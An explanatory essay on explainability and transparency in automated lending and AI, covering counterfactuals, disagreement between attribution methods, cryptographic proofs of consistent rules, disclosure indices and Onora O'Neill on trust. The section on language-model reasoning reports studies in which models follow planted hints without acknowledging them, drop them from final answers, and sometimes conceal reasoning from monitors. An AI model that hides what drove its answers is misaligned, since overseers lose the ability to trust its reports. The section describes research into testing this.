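Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017, an idea that the EU's Court of Justice has since taken up. As Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, summarise their argument, people want explanations in order to understand, contest and alter decisions, and counterfactuals can serve those purposes. To produce one, a computer searches for the closest alternative to the real application that would have got a different result. Any of these single changes would have brought Ana to 400 points or more:

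- 2,500 euros more income (score 400)
- no late payment (score 430)
- two more years at her address (score 400)

Many combinations would work too, such as 1,250 euros more and one extra year. The "closest" change depends on how many euros count as equal to a year or a late payment, and that can't be determined from the data.

The choice affects what Ana does next. She might get a raise, and she can wait two years, but she can't undo a late payment. If the record is wrong and she paid on time, she could contest it, but she may never check it if she hears only about her income.

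A true counterfactual also reveals very little about how the model works. "With an income of 32,500 euros, you would have been approved" is true of the lender's formula, but it would also be true if the lender ignored everything except income and refused everyone below 32,500 euros. Ana would learn what income she needed, with everything else unchanged, but not how the lender calculated the decision.

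### When the explainer and the recipient are opponents

Bordt and colleagues argue that the choices made in producing an explanation matter most when the people giving and receiving it have opposed interests. A company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer wants the doctors who use it to get the most informative explanation. A customer who is refused a loan may use the bank's explanation against it, so the bank has a reason to prefer one that is hard to contest. The bank can produce such an explanation without lying, by choosing the explanation method, the method's settings, the model and often the comparison data.

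In small experiments with a public dataset of German loan applicants, each described by 20 inputs, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for every person. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for a different model that had made the same decision. Ana could therefore earn the extra 2,500 euros and still be refused the loan if the lender had replaced its model in the meantime.

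Another experiment compared two models of the same kind, one trained to classify breast tumours, which reached 96% accuracy, and one trained on random labels, which had nothing to learn. Their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart. Anyone who took a sensible-looking explanation as evidence of a sensible model would have been misled. This doesn't prove that SHAP misdescribed either model, since an explanation can accurately describe a useless model.

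A company can also deliberately make its model's explanations misleading. Many explanation methods run the model on unrealistic inputs, such as a loan applicant who is 19 and has lived at the same address for 30 years. A lender could build a model that discriminates among real applicants but treats these invented ones fairly, so that the explanation hides the discrimination. Bordt and colleagues cite earlier work that used this weakness to manipulate explanations.

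They slightly overstate their case when they conclude that a complicated model has no "true internal reason" for an output, because the model did perform a definite calculation. But there is no unique way to divide responsibility for the result among the inputs, even for simple models. We know exactly how Ana's score was calculated, and the table still gives three different main reasons for it.

Bordt and colleagues expect inherently interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, though they knew of no research that had tested this. Ana's case supports that expectation only if the lender discloses the formula, because she could then work out the other comparisons herself. If the lender sends her only a list of contributions, it can manipulate the explanation as freely with a simple model as with a black box.

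They advise outside examiners to ignore the lender's explanations, because checking that an explanation matches the model requires running the model, and anyone who can run it can test it directly for discrimination. This is persuasive for a regulator with staff and computers, but Ana has neither. If she can't see the formula, an explanation from the lender may be all she gets.

### How often do explanations disagree?

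Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanation methods. Of these, 21 had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the inputs in the same order, around 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order reverses the other. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about defendants, which has only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for multiple defendants. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. LIME and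 a version of SHAP agreed closely on photographs, where both worked with the same kind of image patches and their correlation was 0.90.

Disagreement alone doesn't show that either method is wrong, because they may measure different things. A method that measures sensitivity would rank late payments first in the lender's formula, since each one subtracts 40 points. A Shapley value calculated against the average applicant gives Ana's late payment a score of zero. But users seldom know what a method measures. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they chose between them, in 86% of responses they described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

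The choice of model can change the explanation even if the explanation method stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP attributions of models that made identical predictions, using 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. Attributions mostly agreed between models of the same type, but often disagreed between tree-based and linear models. The 0.5 cut-off is a convention, and some of the disagreement may concern minor inputs that a loan applicant would never be told about. The explanations may also all be faithful, because models can reach the same prediction in different ways, but a lender that chooses a model for its accuracy is still choosing which reasons its customers will receive.

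Pratama and Tseng (2026) found a similar pattern in credit data in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*. They built a model from 32,581 loan applications and explained it with both SHAP and LIME. The two methods' lists of the ten most important inputs had eight in common, but agreed only weakly on the order. The choice of method would therefore matter more under a rule that required the lender to name the main reason than under one that required a list of the important ones.

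### Debugging and recourse

The case for post-hoc methods is much stronger when the reader wants to find a model's faults. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the model. After they saw which parts of each image had driven the predictions, only three did, and the number who suspected that the model was relying on snow rose from 12 to 25. The study had no control group, so some of the change, though probably not most of it, may have come from looking at the same pictures a second time.

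A more realistic case involved a model that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist ones. It was right 94% of the time on posts it had not been trained on. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. On web pages from elsewhere, its accuracy fell to 57%. People with no training in machine learning then improved the model by marking irrelevant words for removal.

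The ambiguity that Bordt and colleagues describe does less harm in debugging, where they accept that post-hoc methods are useful. A developer who suspects that the model relies on snow can remove it from the pictures and see whether the output changes. The explanation only has to suggest something worth testing, and the developer has no reason to choose a misleading explanation.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares local approximations such as LIME's to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Experts who know where an approximation becomes inaccurate can use it to predict what a system will do, but a lay person who receives one as "the explanation" doesn't know its limits and may be misled. Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore want methods that let people ask follow-up questions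 and contest decisions.

Recourse, meaning what people can do to get a better result next time, is the best argument for giving explanations to applicants as well. Ana doesn't need to understand the model to benefit from knowing that another 2,500 euros of income would be enough. She can test the claim by reapplying once she earns that much. If the lender refuses her again and nothing else has changed, either its explanation was false or it has changed its model. But the test could take her a year, and it works only if the lender stands by what it told her.

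### The reasoning that language models write

Few applicants could make sense of a list of attributions, so some researchers propose having a language model turn it into a letter. Pratama and Tseng tried this with a small model of 2.7 billion parameters. They gave it the four most important inputs for an applicant, marked to show whether each raised or lowered the risk. In a case they checked, the letter reversed the direction of three of the four. One case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, and today's much larger models would probably make the mistake less often. Their recommendation to compare the finished letter with the attributions applies to models of any size, because careful instructions don't guarantee a faithful letter.

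A language model could also make the decision itself and write out its reasoning first, which researchers call a chain of thought. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, a chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when the prompt influences the answer only through the written steps. If a detail of Ana's application changes the answer but not the steps, the reasoning is unfaithful, and a reader can't tell from it that the detail mattered.

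Researchers test for such shortcuts by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In an early version of this test in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave hints by, for example, arranging the sample questions so that the correct answers followed a pattern. Models followed the hints without mentioning them.

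Anthropic repeated the exercise in 2025 with models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that omitted these hints also tended to be longer, so the length of an explanation is not evidence that it is faithful.

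Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models answered 498 questions with and without hints, for a total of 41,832 runs, and hints changed the answer in 10,276 of them. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. By this measure, the overall acknowledgment rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Model size made little difference. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

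| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data label this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

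The gap for the professor's hint is large because the two methods apply different standards. The word search counts any mention of the professor, while Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A response that mentions the professor but presents the answer as the model's own work would pass the word search but might fail Claude's check. A single "faithfulness rate" therefore depends on which standard was used.

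The figures are also poor evidence of progress over time. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost double its score in Anthropic's, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was more lenient and the model may have been updated in between.

The final answer shown to the user is usually less informative than the reasoning. Using a simple word search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, an applicant who received only the final answer would usually not learn what had influenced the model.

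Some of the reasoning a model writes may play no part in producing its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study of models' activations which found that some models settle on an answer early and then keep producing reasoning. Other experiments have shown that models can sometimes conceal their reasoning from people who monitor it.

Some researchers reply that an incomplete chain of thought can still be useful, because what it contains is often informative. If the chain of thought for Ana's refusal mentioned her neighbourhood, she would have good evidence for a complaint. If it didn't, an auditor could still test the model with paired applications that differed only in the address.

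### What a duty to explain leaves open

Suppose a law entitled Ana to "an explanation", with no further requirements. The lender could comply by giving her any row of the first table or any item on the list of changes. If it used a language model, it could send her a summary that left out whatever had influenced the model's output.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) identifies five choices behind attribution methods and argues that every method makes assumptions. For a loan, the important choices are what to compare the applicant with, what to substitute for missing inputs and which altered applications count as similar. The paper proposes a ten-item checklist for researchers to report their assumptions when they publish attributions. A regulator could require the same of lenders, and Ana would then at least know that her lender had compared her with the average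 applicant.

A rule would also need a standard of accuracy. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) reviewed 15 surveys of how researchers evaluate explanations. It identified 11 criteria, including fidelity to the model, but found no threshold at which an explanation becomes acceptable. Without a threshold, a court could find one explanation more faithful than another and still not know whether either was good enough.

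A more precisely worded rule could remove some of the lender's freedom. It could let the applicant choose the comparison, as Merrick and Taly recommend, or require the lender to list every change that would by itself have reversed the decision. Ana's three-item list would fit in a short letter. For a model with hundreds of inputs, the list could run to many pages, so someone would have to shorten it, and the rule would need to specify who.

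## What does transparency reveal, and to whom?

Besides explaining a single refusal, Ana's lender could tell applicants that a computer scores them, publish the formula, release the loan records behind it, report how often its predictions fail, admit mistakes, or say why it decided to count years at an address. Ana could use some of this information herself, though some of it would help only a statistician.

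### What a lender can disclose, and who can use it

| What the lender discloses | Who could use it | Who would learn little from it |
|---|---|---|
| A notice that a computer scores applications | Applicants who assumed that a person decided | An auditor, who needs to know how the scoring works |
| The formula or the program's code | Programmers, rival lenders, and Ana if the formula is short | Most applicants, if the model is large |
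| Records of the past loans used in training | Researchers looking for errors or bias | Ana, who wants to know about her own file |
| Test results, such as error rates for men and women | Regulators and campaigners | An applicant asking whether her own refusal was an error |
| Incidents, such as a month of wrongly recorded payments | Regulators and the customers affected | Someone asking whether the formula is fair when it works as intended |
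| The system's purpose and the reasons for its design | The public and the courts | A programmer looking for a bug |

A lender that shows everything to a regulator in confidence leaves Ana uninformed. If it instead sends every refused applicant a clear and accurate letter, Ana learns why she scored 390, but she can't tell from her letter whether the lender turns away more women than men who would have repaid. Someone has to compare the records of many applicants to find that out.

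Disclosure can also concern the companies behind a system. Aula and Erkkilä (2024), in *AI and transparency*, point out that public bodies often depend on private technology whose developers keep its workings as business secrets, which makes it hard to tell who is responsible for a mistake. They also doubt that publishing training data does much to help people harmed by a system, because developers can use the data to improve the system but publication doesn't give anyone a way to obtain redress.

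Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom*, conclude that holding an algorithm accountable requires a "critical audience", and that most people lack the knowledge or resources to fill that role. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 400 people about generative AI: 250 ordinary users, 94 people who build AI products and 56 who work on AI policy. All three groups wanted much the same from transparency, above all assurance about accuracy and privacy. But 53% of builders said current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 49% of the policy group and 28% of users. Builders were also more likely than users to be familiar with system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's testing and known risks (73% compared with 29%). The sample wasn't random (most of the policy group came through personal contacts), so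 the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

What people want to know also depends on what they are doing. For a low-stakes question, 12% of users ranked a statement of the system's limits among the three most useful kinds of information, compared with 44% for a health question. A company that writes one document for everyone can't easily allow for this difference.

### Three sources of opacity

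In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people can't see how an algorithm works. The organisation may keep it secret, which disclosure fixes. But even after disclosure, the people looking may lack the technical skill to read it, or the model may be too large and complex for anyone to follow.

Secrecy is the only obstacle to Ana understanding the lender's model, and the same may be true for defendants scored by COMPAS. If the lender's model were a program of several thousand lines, publishing it would be enough to help a programmer, but Ana would also need training or an expert's help.

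Researchers can't fully explain an open-weight language model's answers, even though they have all its parameters. Better methods of interpretation would help them, but more disclosure of the model wouldn't.

### Seeing and knowing

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) question the idea that seeing inside a system is enough to understand and govern it. They list ten limits of this ideal, several of which would apply even to a simple formula.

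Exposure may change nothing, because it works by shaming and so fails against an organisation that doesn't mind being shamed and has no one above it with the power to act. If Ana's lender is the only one in town, it could carry on as before even if a newspaper published its formula. Disclosure also leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and compare it with anything other lenders publish. An organisation can deliberately make this harder by releasing so many documents that the important ones are hard to find.

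Disclosure can also do harm by exposing private information or revealing the plans of vulnerable groups to people who want to intimidate them. This is an argument against disclosing some things at all, whereas the other limits mostly show that disclosure isn't enough.

Even complete access doesn't guarantee understanding. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers with full access to the system couldn't say exactly where the problem arose. Ananny and Crawford argue that people learn about complex systems by experimenting with them as well as looking at them. A system that keeps learning from new data may also soon differ from the version its owner disclosed.

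They recommend looking "across" a system, at the people and institutions connected to it, as well as inside it. In Ana's case, these would include the clerk who records late payments and the manager who set the cut-off at 400. If the clerk entered her payment under the wrong date, nobody could discover this by studying the formula.

Defenders of disclosure can accept nearly all of this, but they reply that accountability has several stages: someone obtains reliable information, questions those responsible, judges their answers and imposes consequences. If a newspaper exposes a bad formula and no authority acts, the town needs a stronger authority, and making the formula secret again would only remove the evidence. Ana doesn't have to be the critical audience herself. A journalist, a consumer group or an academic can study the records and report problems on behalf of people who can't.

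The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what can happen when people can't see the information behind decisions about them. The tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess claims, and it disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children went into foster care. When victims tried to challenge the system, officials told them they couldn't access its inputs. This left the families with little basis for a challenge, though publishing the inputs would not in itself have compensated anyone.

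This defence favours original records over explanations. A lender that explains itself chooses what to mention, and outsiders can check its account only if they can see material the lender didn't write for them. The lender wouldn't have to give everything to everyone, because an auditor could examine loan records in confidence. That would protect other borrowers' privacy, but the public would have to take the auditor's word for the result.

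### Fishbowl and reasoned transparency

*Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2019) draws a related distinction for US government agencies. "Fishbowl" transparency lets the public see what officials are doing, for example through open meetings or requests for documents. The name goes back to a 1983 memo at the Environmental Protection Agency. "Reasoned" transparency requires the government to disclose its justification for acting, by applying principles to the evidence and showing why it rejected the alternatives.

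A calendar showing that an official met a lobbyist the day before a decision is fishbowl information. It may help a historian explain the decision, but it doesn't settle whether it was sound. If a public agency ran Ana's loan scheme, fishbowl transparency could give her the formula and the minutes of the meeting that approved it. Under reasoned transparency, the agency would have to justify counting years at an address.

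Coglianese and Lehr think machine learning poses a distinctive problem only for reasoned transparency. Secrecy about a contractor's software is an older problem, which agencies can address by negotiating different contracts or building their own systems. They conclude that an agency can satisfy US law by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. However, an applicant could receive such an explanation and still not know what decided her case.

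The two kinds of transparency are also connected, because an agency can't give reasons for a decision without disclosing some of the facts behind it. In Wisconsin, a defendant objected that a judge had considered a COMPAS score in sentencing although its owner kept the method secret. The state's Supreme Court rejected the argument in 2016 because the owner had published the list of inputs and the defendant could check his own answers and criminal record. By the same reasoning, Ana could correct a payment wrongly recorded as late but would never find out that it had lowered her score by 40 points.

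A Houston school district used scores that a contractor calculated with secret equations and code as grounds for dismissing teachers. Nine teachers and their union sued, and in 2017 a federal judge declined to dismiss their claim that this denied them due process. Without the equations and code, the judge wrote, the scores would remain a "mysterious 'black box'" that nobody could challenge. The judge left the contractor's trade secrets protected, so if the teachers won, the district would have to find a method that didn't depend on them. The ruling was preliminary, and a jury could still have found that the teachers had enough information.

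### Proving that one rule applied to everyone

There are options between publishing a rule and keeping it secret. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue that publishing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that a process is fair.

Publishing the code may not be enough, because even experts struggle to predict what a program will do by reading it. If a computer learned the rule from data, the code may contain only the learning method, in which case Ana wouldn't find the number 40 in it. She also couldn't tell whether the published program was the one that scored her. Checking is even harder when a program makes random choices. In a computerised visa lottery, officials could rerun a correctly written program until their favourites won, and nobody could detect this from the code.

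Publication may also be unnecessary, because a lender can prove some facts about a rule while keeping it secret. Kroll and colleagues focus on "procedural regularity". A lender has this if it fixed its rule before it knew who would apply, used the same rule for everyone, and can reproduce each decision from the rule and the applicant's facts. It could prove this to Ana in four steps:

1. Before taking applications, it seals the formula with a cryptographic commitment and publishes the sealed version somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper.
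2. For each applicant, it also seals the facts it used and the result.
3. It issues a zero-knowledge proof that the sealed formula, applied to the sealed facts, gives the sealed result. Such a proof convinces people that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.
4. Ana checks the proof, and the lender lets her open the envelope that holds her own facts. If she sues, it can give the court the formula and a key, and the court can confirm that this is the formula it sealed at the start.

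A commitment works like a sealed envelope: nobody can read the contents, and the lender can't swap them. One standard scheme, named after the cryptographer Torben Pedersen, seals a number *m* like this:

sealed(m) = gᵐ × hʳ

Here *g* and *h* are public numbers and *r* is a random number that the lender keeps secret. The arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a huge prime. Nobody can work out *m* from the sealed value, because every possible *m* fits some value of *r*. As long as the lender doesn't know how *g* and *h* are related, it would have to solve a problem beyond today's computers to claim later that it had sealed a different number.

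Multiplying sealed values adds the numbers inside them, which suits a formula like the lender's. Suppose the lender has published its four parameters in sealed form. Ana can combine them using her income of 30, her one late payment and her two years:

sealed(300) × sealed(4)³⁰ × sealed(−40)¹ × sealed(5)² = sealed(390)

The lender then gives her the random number that belongs to the product, and she checks that the envelope contains 390. She now knows that the four secret parameters produce her score, but not what they are. Every other applicant can run the same check against the same four published values.

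If the lender revealed everyone's score, the four parameters would not stay secret for long, because four applicants with sufficiently different facts could combine those facts with their scores and solve for them. The lender could instead keep the scores sealed and prove only that Ana's is below 400. In a typical zero-knowledge proof, her computer sends random challenges about the sealed number. The lender can answer them all if its claim is true but will almost certainly fail if the claim is false, and the answers don't help her work out the number. More complicated models need longer proofs, and Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can be inefficient for some uses.

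*Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, a talk on the same approach, describes combining commitments and proofs into logs that anyone can verify. The public can immediately confirm that all decisions followed the same policy, and investigators have a record to examine later. A lender could still refuse to open a commitment or destroy the key, but this would be obvious, and a court could assume the worst about the contents.

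None of this shows that the rule is a good one. If the formula took 60 points off everyone born abroad, the lender could prove just as convincingly that it had applied the formula to everyone. The proof would also succeed if Ana's late payment were a clerk's mistake, because it confirms only the calculation, not the facts that went into it. Kroll and colleagues say that showing a procedure to be well justified is "a separate challenge". Their methods can establish some other properties, such as that a credit model doesn't use race as an input. The model might still use neighbourhood, which can have much the same effect.

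### How much companies disclose

The best-known measure of disclosure by AI companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models launched in 2023. Foundation models are large models, such as those behind chatbots, that people can adapt to many tasks. The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point, covering what goes into a model (data, computing power and labour), the model itself, and how people use it after release.

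The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell by 17 points in 2025. Smith and colleagues cite the drop as evidence that companies have not improved, but it probably overstates the change in companies' behaviour, because the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and scored some companies for the first time. Companies remained especially opaque about training data, and many didn't disclose even the size of their models. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. IBM's result suggests that a company can meet nearly all the indicators if it wants to, although some companies may have more to lose from copyright claims or competitors if they disclose more.

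The index measures only disclosure, so a company that reported poor safety results could outscore one that withheld good ones. Since few ordinary users have heard of system cards, a company could also gain points for information that hardly any of its customers will read.

### What governments list in their registers

Some governments publish registers of the AI systems they use. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, cite an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI somewhere in government. Only three reported a mandatory register of uses, and ten more had one that agencies could contribute to voluntarily.

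Das and Guha compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries and sorted the registers' contents into 23 kinds of information. Every register named the system and the organisation responsible, and most included a description. Only the American and Dutch registers had a field for risks, and only the French and Dutch registers had one for the legal basis. Only the American register had a field for appeals. Someone who was refused a benefit could therefore use a typical register to find out which agency ran the system, but not how to challenge the decision.

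A register can include many fields that officials don't fill in. The American register covered 21 of the 23 kinds of information, more than Singapore's (8) or Argentina's (5). But its fields were only 55% complete on average, compared with 100% for the other two, and agencies often left fields blank, including the one on appeals.

Registers that cover the same country can also list different systems. The Dutch government's register had 1,507 entries and a separate European collection had 168 for the Netherlands, but Das and Guha could match only nine entries across the two. They may have missed some matches, because the same system can have different names in the two lists. Even so, a journalist who relied on only one list could miss many systems on the other, and any that appear on neither.

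## Why did Onora O'Neill doubt that transparency builds trust?

The OECD and other AI policy bodies treat disclosure as a route to public trust. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, disputed this idea 17 years before the OECD adopted its AI principles. The text comes from her Reith Lectures, an annual BBC series, and its examples are British hospitals, schools, universities and companies. Politicians and campaigners believed the public had stopped trusting such institutions and proposed more accountability and transparency as the cure.

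### Secrecy, deception and candour

O'Neill starts from the claim that people need trust because guarantees are always incomplete. An auditor can check a company's accounts, but someone has to trust the auditor or check the auditor's work, and the checking has to stop somewhere. The practical problem is how to place trust sensibly without proof.

Trust often goes together with secrecy. Close relatives don't tell each other everything about their finances or health, and patients confide in doctors who will keep what they hear private. O'Neill argues that deception, rather than secrecy, undermines trust. Deception, unlike error, is deliberate. A club secretary who sends out the wrong date for a meeting is deceiving people if the aim is to keep a rival away, but is merely irritating if it was a mistake.

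Transparency removes secrecy but may not reduce deception. Ana's lender could publish its formula, its accounts and the minutes of every meeting, and still falsely tell her that it had double-checked her payment record. O'Neill accepts that some secrecy supports deception and that some kinds of transparency indirectly reduce deception, but she thinks many kinds do not.

People who know that everything they write will become public may also be less candid and "massage the truth", as when head teachers and employers write bland, uninformative references. If an analyst at the lender thought the points for staying at one address were unfair, but expected a newspaper to print the staff's emails, the analyst might raise the worry only in conversation, or not at all. The published emails would then be misleading even if none were left out. Publicity has this effect only on the people around the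 formula, which gives Ana 390 points whether or not anyone is watching.

Even honest disclosure can confuse people if there is too much of it. Readers who can't sort the information themselves depend on journalists, officials or experts, and O'Neill points out that this help will increase trust only if readers already trust the people who provide it. This is a good objection to publishing documents and expecting trust to follow, but it matters less over time, because an auditor who turns out to be right year after year can earn readers' trust.

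If these premises are true, transparency alone does not give people good reasons to trust. To show that transparency usually reduces trust, we would also need to know how often publicity makes people less candid and how often it stops them from lying.

### Tracing a claim to its source

O'Neill thinks people place trust well when they can trace a particular claim to its source and run some checks on that source. In everyday life they do this by asking questions and judging the answers. She recalls that Socrates published nothing because he didn't want his words to circulate where people couldn't question him about them. Reading a claim in a second newspaper gives no further reason to trust it if both papers copied it from the same place.

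In 2002 she thought digital technology had made such checks harder. It let people spread falsehoods as easily as facts, at almost no cost, and readers often couldn't tell who had asserted, compiled or endorsed what they were reading. Much of the new communication was also one-way, so they couldn't ask. She returned to the subject in *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age* (2019), a lecture that draws on work about online platforms and disinformation. In one note she says that consumer rankings help people place trust only if a representative sample has rated a standardised product. In another she cites her article from the year before, "Facebook's trust rankings can't be trusted". These texts are about how people judge what they read and hear, so applying her tests to an automated loan decision extends her argument.

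Tracing a claim requires some disclosure, because the source has to identify itself and answer questions. O'Neill therefore criticizes "indiscriminate" transparency, and her criticism does not apply to a lender that tells Ana who recorded her late payment and how to reach them.

### Well-placed trust and mistrust

In her part of *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017), a British Academy briefing note written with Bardrick, O'Neill calls it foolish to aim simply for more trust. The American financier Bernie Madoff conned hundreds of people out of billions of dollars over almost two decades, and nobody would suggest they should have trusted him more. She thinks the aim should be well-placed trust and well-placed mistrust. If Ana's lender falsifies its records, for example, a policy works when it leads Ana to stop trusting the lender.

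To place trust well, people have to judge whether someone is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand.

| Standard | Meaning | What Ana would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Truthful claims and commitments | Does the lender really use the formula it sent her? |
| Competence | Ability at the relevant task | Does it record payments accurately, and do its scores predict repayment? |
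| Reliability | Being honest and competent consistently | Will it be as careful with her next application? |

O'Neill calls these three standards indispensable but says they aren't the only ones. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she also listed motivation. Motivation seems worth keeping as a standard for lenders, because a lender could meet the other three and still design its loans to profit from customers who fall behind.

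The judgement concerns particular people and particular tasks. Someone might reasonably trust a bank with a current account but not with their life savings. Opinion polls blur such distinctions. In a 2007 poll that O'Neill cites, 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists, but neither figure would help a patient decide whether to believe a particular doctor. In a 2018 essay on linking trust to trustworthiness, she similarly objected that surveys of people's attitudes are little help in deciding whom to trust if they ignore whether those attitudes fit the evidence.

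Ana can use information to judge the lender only if it is accessible (she can get hold of it), intelligible (she can understand it) and assessable (she can check it). A formula on a web page she never finds isn't accessible to her, and one written in a programmer's notation isn't intelligible. A letter saying that she paid late in March meets all three conditions, because she can read it and compare it with her bank statement. She can't do the same with a promise that the lender scores everyone by the same formula. The cryptographic proof that Kroll and colleagues designed would let her computer check that promise, but she would then have to trust whoever wrote the software.

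O'Neill therefore asks for "actual communication rather than transparency". She describes transparency as only putting content in the public domain. For example, she says that patients often can't understand medical consent forms. A signature protects the doctor from liability, but the patient might have trusted the doctor more after a simplified, honest account of the treatment. A lender could likewise send Ana twenty pages about its model and have her tick a box to say she had read them.

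### Intelligent accountability

O'Neill objected that the accountability reforms of the previous two decades rewarded the wrong things. Governments chose measures that were easy to count, such as exam results and waiting lists. This gave schools a reason to choose easier exams, even if the syllabus was worse, and hospitals a reason to favour whichever procedures shortened the list fastest. She thought the real demands came from regulators, ministries and funders, even though league tables were supposed to make institutions answer to the public.

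O'Neill's alternative, "intelligent accountability", would leave institutions some room to govern themselves within a framework of financial and other reporting. They would account for their successes and failures to independent people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it. Statisticians and former loan officers might examine Ana's lender every year, for example, and be free to open any file and question any employee. This would cost more than setting a simple target, but a lender told to approve 60% of applicants could meet that target by lending to people who can't repay.

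Ana would still have to trust the examiners. O'Neill accepts this and says there is no complete answer to the old question of who will guard the guardians. Examiners need more than time and experience, as the case of Enron shows. The American energy company collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, and its auditors, who had plenty of both, also earned large consulting fees from it. O'Neill's proposal therefore depends heavily on the examiners' independence, as does the work of the outside evaluators whom some AI companies now let in.

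In 2009 O'Neill added that accountability is meant to give institutions an incentive to behave well and to give the public evidence it can use. She warned against serving these purposes separately, with proper audits for professionals and public relations for everyone else. An examiner's report that only other examiners could read would not help Ana decide whether to apply again.

### Did trust fall as transparency grew?

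O'Neill also argued that although the public had more information about institutions by 2002 than ever before, trust "seemingly has receded as transparency has advanced". If transparency built trust, we would expect trust to have grown.

This is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage in the same lectures, where she says there isn't very good evidence that people trust less than they used to. Polls record what people say, but many who tell pollsters that they distrust doctors or the police still want their operations and call the police when they fear trouble. Anyone who seriously doubted the tap water could boil it or buy bottled water. O'Neill concluded that Britain had a "culture of suspicion", which might not be a crisis of trust.

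Her later statements don't settle the matter. In 2009 she relied on polls that generally showed declining trust, and said that anyone who saw such a pattern elsewhere would assume they were using the wrong remedy. In 2017 she wrote that polls showed little change in trust in recent years.

Little of O'Neill's argument depends on the trend in the polls. Her points about deception, candour and checking would stand even if trust had risen. The polls do count against the reformers she was answering, who had promised that public trust would revive, but they are weak evidence that transparency reduced trust. They may not measure trust well, and even if they do, much else changed in those decades and trust might have fallen further without disclosure. Some of any fall could also be well-placed mistrust, as people learned of real misconduct. Without the trend, O'Neill has reasons to expect that transparency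 will damage trust in some cases, but no evidence that it has done so overall.

O'Neill accepts that people's actions are also poor evidence of trust where they have no choice, as when a town has only one lender. The British Academy's *Trust in Public Life* records a 2008 panel discussion that included O'Neill. One speaker thought the public had probably become more suspicious of the motives of people in public life, but called moderate suspicion healthy when dealing with power.

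### Does disclosure deter misconduct?

Defenders of transparency can reply that people behave better when others can see what they are doing. In 2002 O'Neill wrote that transparency does nothing to reduce deception unless someone has already deceived. That overlooks deterrence, since a lender that expects inspectors may never falsify its records. She later granted part of this point. In a 2009 lecture she said that accountability works partly by identifying and punishing untrustworthy conduct, and in a 2017 note she wrote that transparency creates "certain incentives" to meet expected standards, but that this is not enough.

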